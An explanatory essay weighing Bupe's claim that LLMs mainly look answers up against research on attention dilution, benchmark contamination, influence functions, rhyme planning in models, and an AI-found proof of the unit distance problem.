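Bupe has proposed a reason why length itself might cause trouble: he argues that attention blurs long contexts. Attention is the part of an LLM that decides how much each earlier token matters to the next step. It gives every token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' information in those proportions. If one token's score exceeds the scores of n − 1 equal competitors by g, its weight is

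e^g / (e^g + n − 1).

With g = 10, the weight is about 0.96 among 1,000 tokens and 0.02 among a million, so Bupe's worry is correct for a fixed gap. But the gap needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length, and a gap of 16.9 restores the weight to 0.96 among a million tokens. A developer could make the gap grow this way by multiplying all scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the length. That factor doubles between 1,000 and a million tokens, which raises the gap to 20 and the weight above 0.99. A developer could also discard most tokens before computing the weights. If the important token is kept along with 999 others, its weight returns to 0.96.

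Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer evidence that something like this blur affects real models. They propose that attention gives slightly wrong weights to irrelevant tokens, that these errors add up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. When q = 2, it reduces to

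a = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. For r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

They tested the formula on eight tasks and three models, with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled ten disks at random, so that a memorised answer would fail, and gave the models a rule for finding each move. To find move 12, for example, a model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds the lowest 1 in the third place, and moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell along the predicted curve as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated noise explains these errors better than a collapse of reasoning does. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so the result supports their explanation but does not prove it.

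The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted again when they forced it to follow one method. This exception helps Bupe, because a model that had learned only the 200-entry table would not need to change methods.

They also found a remedy that doesn't require changing the model. For multiplication, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. With these labels, Flash outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro given a plain prompt.

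A more drastic remedy is to start afresh at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Each model call handled one move, and an answer won once it led the alternatives by a set number of votes. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, requiring a four-vote lead cuts the error rate per move to about one in 96 million. The chance of any mistake in a million moves is then roughly 1%.

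Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this in Checker Jumping, where GPT-5.2 and o4-mini were right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. To fix this, they had the model work out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, so that a bad move could become apparent a little later. GPT-5.2 then solved puzzles with 17 pieces of each colour, which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The prompt contained the winning strategy, and ordinary code broke the long problem into short ones, restarted the model and counted the votes. The result therefore shows that a fitted function can make hundreds of correct moves in a row with this support, but not that the model would have discovered the method or kept track of its place without help.

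## 2025: whether language models look answers up or plan ahead

Apple's researchers had tried to avoid questions whose answers a model might have seen in training. Bupe had raised this worry about IQ tests four months earlier, on 4 February 2025, when he argued that an LLM taking one retrieves answers it has in effect indexed and guesses the rest. If so, the score means little, because an IQ test compares people on problems they haven't seen. Someone who had memorised the answer key would score highly without being any cleverer.

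Bupe proposed comparing the model with a system that only looks things up in the same training set. Suppose the data contain answers to a fraction f of the questions, and each question has m options. A system that retrieves what it can and guesses the rest will score, on average,

f + (1 − f)/m.

A model that had stored 60% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 70% on average. A score of 72% would therefore be almost no evidence of anything beyond lookup and guessing. A model that scored 95% would have answered about seven-eighths of the remaining questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

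This is a good proposal, but deciding what counts as a match is hard. Suppose the training data contain the series 2, 4, 8, 16 with the answer 32, and the test question is what follows 3, 6, 12, 24. The stored answer is wrong, and getting 48 requires the doubling rule. A lookup system that could adapt the stored answer would already be doing some of what the test measures.

### Searching the training data

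Bupe added that outsiders can't make the comparison because they don't have the data. That is still true of the leading commercial models, so researchers look for indirect signs of contamination, which means that the training data included test questions or answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a scan of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It classed 13.8% of them as contaminated and estimated that this raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the category. Six models also answered 100 reworded questions, and wording that referred to things indirectly lowered their accuracy by 7 points on average, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. A model scoring 85% would keep most of its score after drops of this size.

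When a model's training data is open, researchers can search it directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of text used to train Olmo 3, including all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose or solve the same problem as a test question in different words. A program found the texts closest in meaning, and another LLM judged whether they matched. For example, one test problem was to write code that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing.

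They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters look for matching strings of text, and the best of them removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers also found that Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles, an error Olmo's developers have since fixed.

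Bupe was therefore right to suspect contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues tested his explanation, though without building his lookup system. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Lookup can't explain the gain on the half they hadn't trained it on, because they had supplied no answers for those questions and had found no MuSR duplicates when they searched Olmo's data.

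The model hadn't become better at reasoning in general, as far as they could tell. Its score on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because the score was close to chance throughout. The MBPP results were mixed. Exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied problems and only 2 on the others, which looks much more like lookup. Reworded versions raised it by 9 points on the reworded problems and 7 on the others, and also raised the score on a separate programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

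A model can thus learn a type of question without storing the answers or acquiring a broad ability. IQ tests tend to reuse a few types of question, so a high score might come from practice on the format. Bupe's comparison with pure lookup would not account for this.

### Which documents influence an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started from a model's answers and worked back to the documents behind them. They estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Retraining the model without each document would be impossibly expensive, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

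influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L.

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's prediction error on the document, and H describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change. ∇ denotes the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The influence is large when training on the document moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

They applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as computing (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for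 the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, in ones that had not ranked as influential.

The influential documents for mathematics often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents with code or a formula for the slope,

m = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁).

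A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, despite their different numbers.

Bupe's account therefore fits the factual questions fairly well and the mathematical ones badly. Even if the model looks up the formula, as he could reply, it must still put new numbers into it, and the result need not be stored anywhere. This fits better with his broader claim that models recombine their training data, which the experiment does not refute.

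Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the training data, so the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample. They consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. They also chose kinds of problems that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so their results provide little evidence about what models do with problems that are hard for them.

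### Removing the right answer

In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), of UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, tried to make recall useless. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model could no longer pick the option it associated with the question and had to reject every other option instead. Across 16 models, accuracy fell by 10% to 93% of its original value.

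The group's earlier version, *None of the Others* (2025), reports that scores fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on a private set of university entrance questions. On MMLU in English, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

The lowest scores don't fit Bupe's account, though the results seem to support it overall. A system that found no stored answer and guessed among four options would get 25%, far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9%, so that model must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models learned in training that "none of the others" is rarely correct. If so, part of the drop in accuracy comes from a bias against that phrase rather than from dependence on recall. At the high end, o3-mini's 65% is much too high for guessing.

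The private questions are a cleaner test because nobody had published them. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that the models did slightly better on them than on MMLU, the public test. They should have done much worse if they owed their scores mainly to stored test questions. Replacing the right answer did lower scores more on MMLU, which is a sign of some contamination. Scores fell least for models trained specifically for reasoning. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the study doesn't directly measure current ones.

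### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model could both look answers up and plan ahead, but Bupe's picture of an LLM leaves little room for reasoning or planning. In March 2025, Anthropic reported evidence that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. The researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

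The researchers had expected the model to improvise, reaching "starving" and only then choosing a word that both rhymed and made sense. To check, they trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit".

At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". This alone could be a side effect, because "carrot" is associated with "rabbit" and a network can represent a word without ever using it.

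When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed the rhyme and inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The same change at other tokens had no effect.

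This is implicit planning, in which the network internally selects a later word and that selection shapes the words before it. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

On 30 March 2025, Bupe offered a different description of the layers that every token passes through, in which the early layers encode the text and the later ones decode it into output. On this view, "rabbit" could be part of the model's summary of the first line rather than a plan.

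That explains how researchers could detect the word at the line break, but not why the interventions changed the second line. If "rabbit" were an unused part of the summary, suppressing it should have had no effect on that line. Bupe could answer that the model uses the summary to produce later tokens, so changing the summary naturally changes what the model writes. This is probably true, but then the summary contains a word that the model has yet to write, and that word affects the ones before it, which is all that implicit planning means here. Encoding and decoding happen from layer to layer at one token, whereas planning links an earlier token to a later one, so a model can do both.

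The experiment doesn't show more elaborate planning, such as comparing several complete lines and choosing the best. The "green" result suggests a limit to the model's planning, since nothing later in the process restored the rhyme.

### Rhymes in other models

Anthropic's evidence came from one private model and a method that few outsiders could afford to repeat. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. To shift a model from one rhyme to another, say from "sick" to "pain", they averaged its internal activity at the end of many first lines with each rhyme. They then computed

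s = 1.5 × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

and added s to the activity at a single token near the end of a new first line.

The second line usually changed its rhyme to match, and often its wording too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When shifted towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In a separate test, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already favoured that rhyme.

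They found a similar effect in answers to questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, before it reached the noun.

The change worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but had a pronounced effect at the line break in only two model types, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This leaves more room for Bupe's account than Anthropic's experiment did, because a change at the last word may only alter the model's record of how that word sounds, so that it rhymes with the wrong sound. That would be encoding, as Bupe argues, and wouldn't require the model to have chosen a particular final word. But his account must still explain why the wording before the rhyme changed and how the model chose between "a" and "an".

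*Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, tested more directly whether models use the rhyme information that can be detected in them. In three families of models, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But when they swapped that activity between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. For the other models, Bupe's caution about reading a plan into a detected word was justified at the line break.

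*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, requiring that the same internal representation cause both the later word and the earlier words that make it fit. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" led them to write "an" first. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. The evidence contradicts a flat denial that LLMs plan, but the planning found so far is short-range and inconsistent.

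### Curation as programming

On 28 September 2025, Bupe argued that curating training data is an implicit form of programming. Developers don't write the rules themselves, but they choose the examples that produce the rules, so on this view they deserve much of the credit for what a model can do.

The description fits supervised fine-tuning, because people or other models write the example answers. The MuSR experiment comes close to demonstrating this, since a few hundred chosen examples raised a score by 20 points with little sign of wider improvement. Developers could even do this deliberately by covering every common task in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might be very useful even if its generalisation were shallow.

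Reinforcement learning on checkable answers fits less well. Developers supply problems and a program that marks the results, and the model generates its own attempts. In a simple version, each attempt receives the weight

wᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average over all attempts at the problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, r̄ is 0.25. Training then makes the two successes more likely, with weight 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with weight −0.25 each. Nobody has to write a solution, or even know one, provided that the program can check the answer.

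People still design the problems and the checks. But a teacher who sets exercises and marks only the final answers hasn't programmed the pupil's method, and "programming" would lose much of its meaning if it included that. The formula does support Bupe's view in one respect. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must therefore already succeed sometimes, and that initial ability comes from earlier training on data that people selected.

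Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gives a more detailed version of the skeptical case in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* He thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On his account, the steps a model writes out fill its context with text that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as mumbling related words can jog a person's memory. They don't record a chain of thought. He attributes the models' large improvement in coding and mathematics to rewards, because a program can check the results in those fields.

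His laboratory found that replacing correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of some open models' written steps had minimal effect on the answer. These results are a good reason not to treat the written steps as a transcript of what the network did. But a network can also compute things it never writes down, so the results don't show that it looked the answer up.

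### Answers that nobody had

Open problems in mathematics avoid contamination, because their answers can't be in anyone's training data. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For four points the maximum is five, reached by placing them at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. It is hard to determine how the maximum grows as n becomes very large.

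According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved the problem in one shot. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated that it relied on its own written working, without Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Other systems, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, do use such a checker. A computer check establishes that a proof is correct rather than merely plausible, but it doesn't show how the model found the proof.

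The result is clear evidence against Bupe's February 2025 claim if he meant it to cover everything LLMs do. The model could not have retrieved the solution, and a guess has practically no chance of producing a long correct proof. The result also weakens the claim about curation, since the people who chose the data did not have the proof to include. It is consistent with Bupe's broader view that models recombine what they were trained on, because a new proof can be a new arrangement of known methods. But the same is true of many human proofs, so recombination in this sense does not distinguish the model from a mathematician.

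Kambhampati accepts the achievement but doubts the usual explanation of it. Outsiders have little evidence to test either view. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's working, which two experts prepared with the help of another OpenAI model. Without the training data, nobody outside the company can check how close the model's argument was to the nearest existing one.
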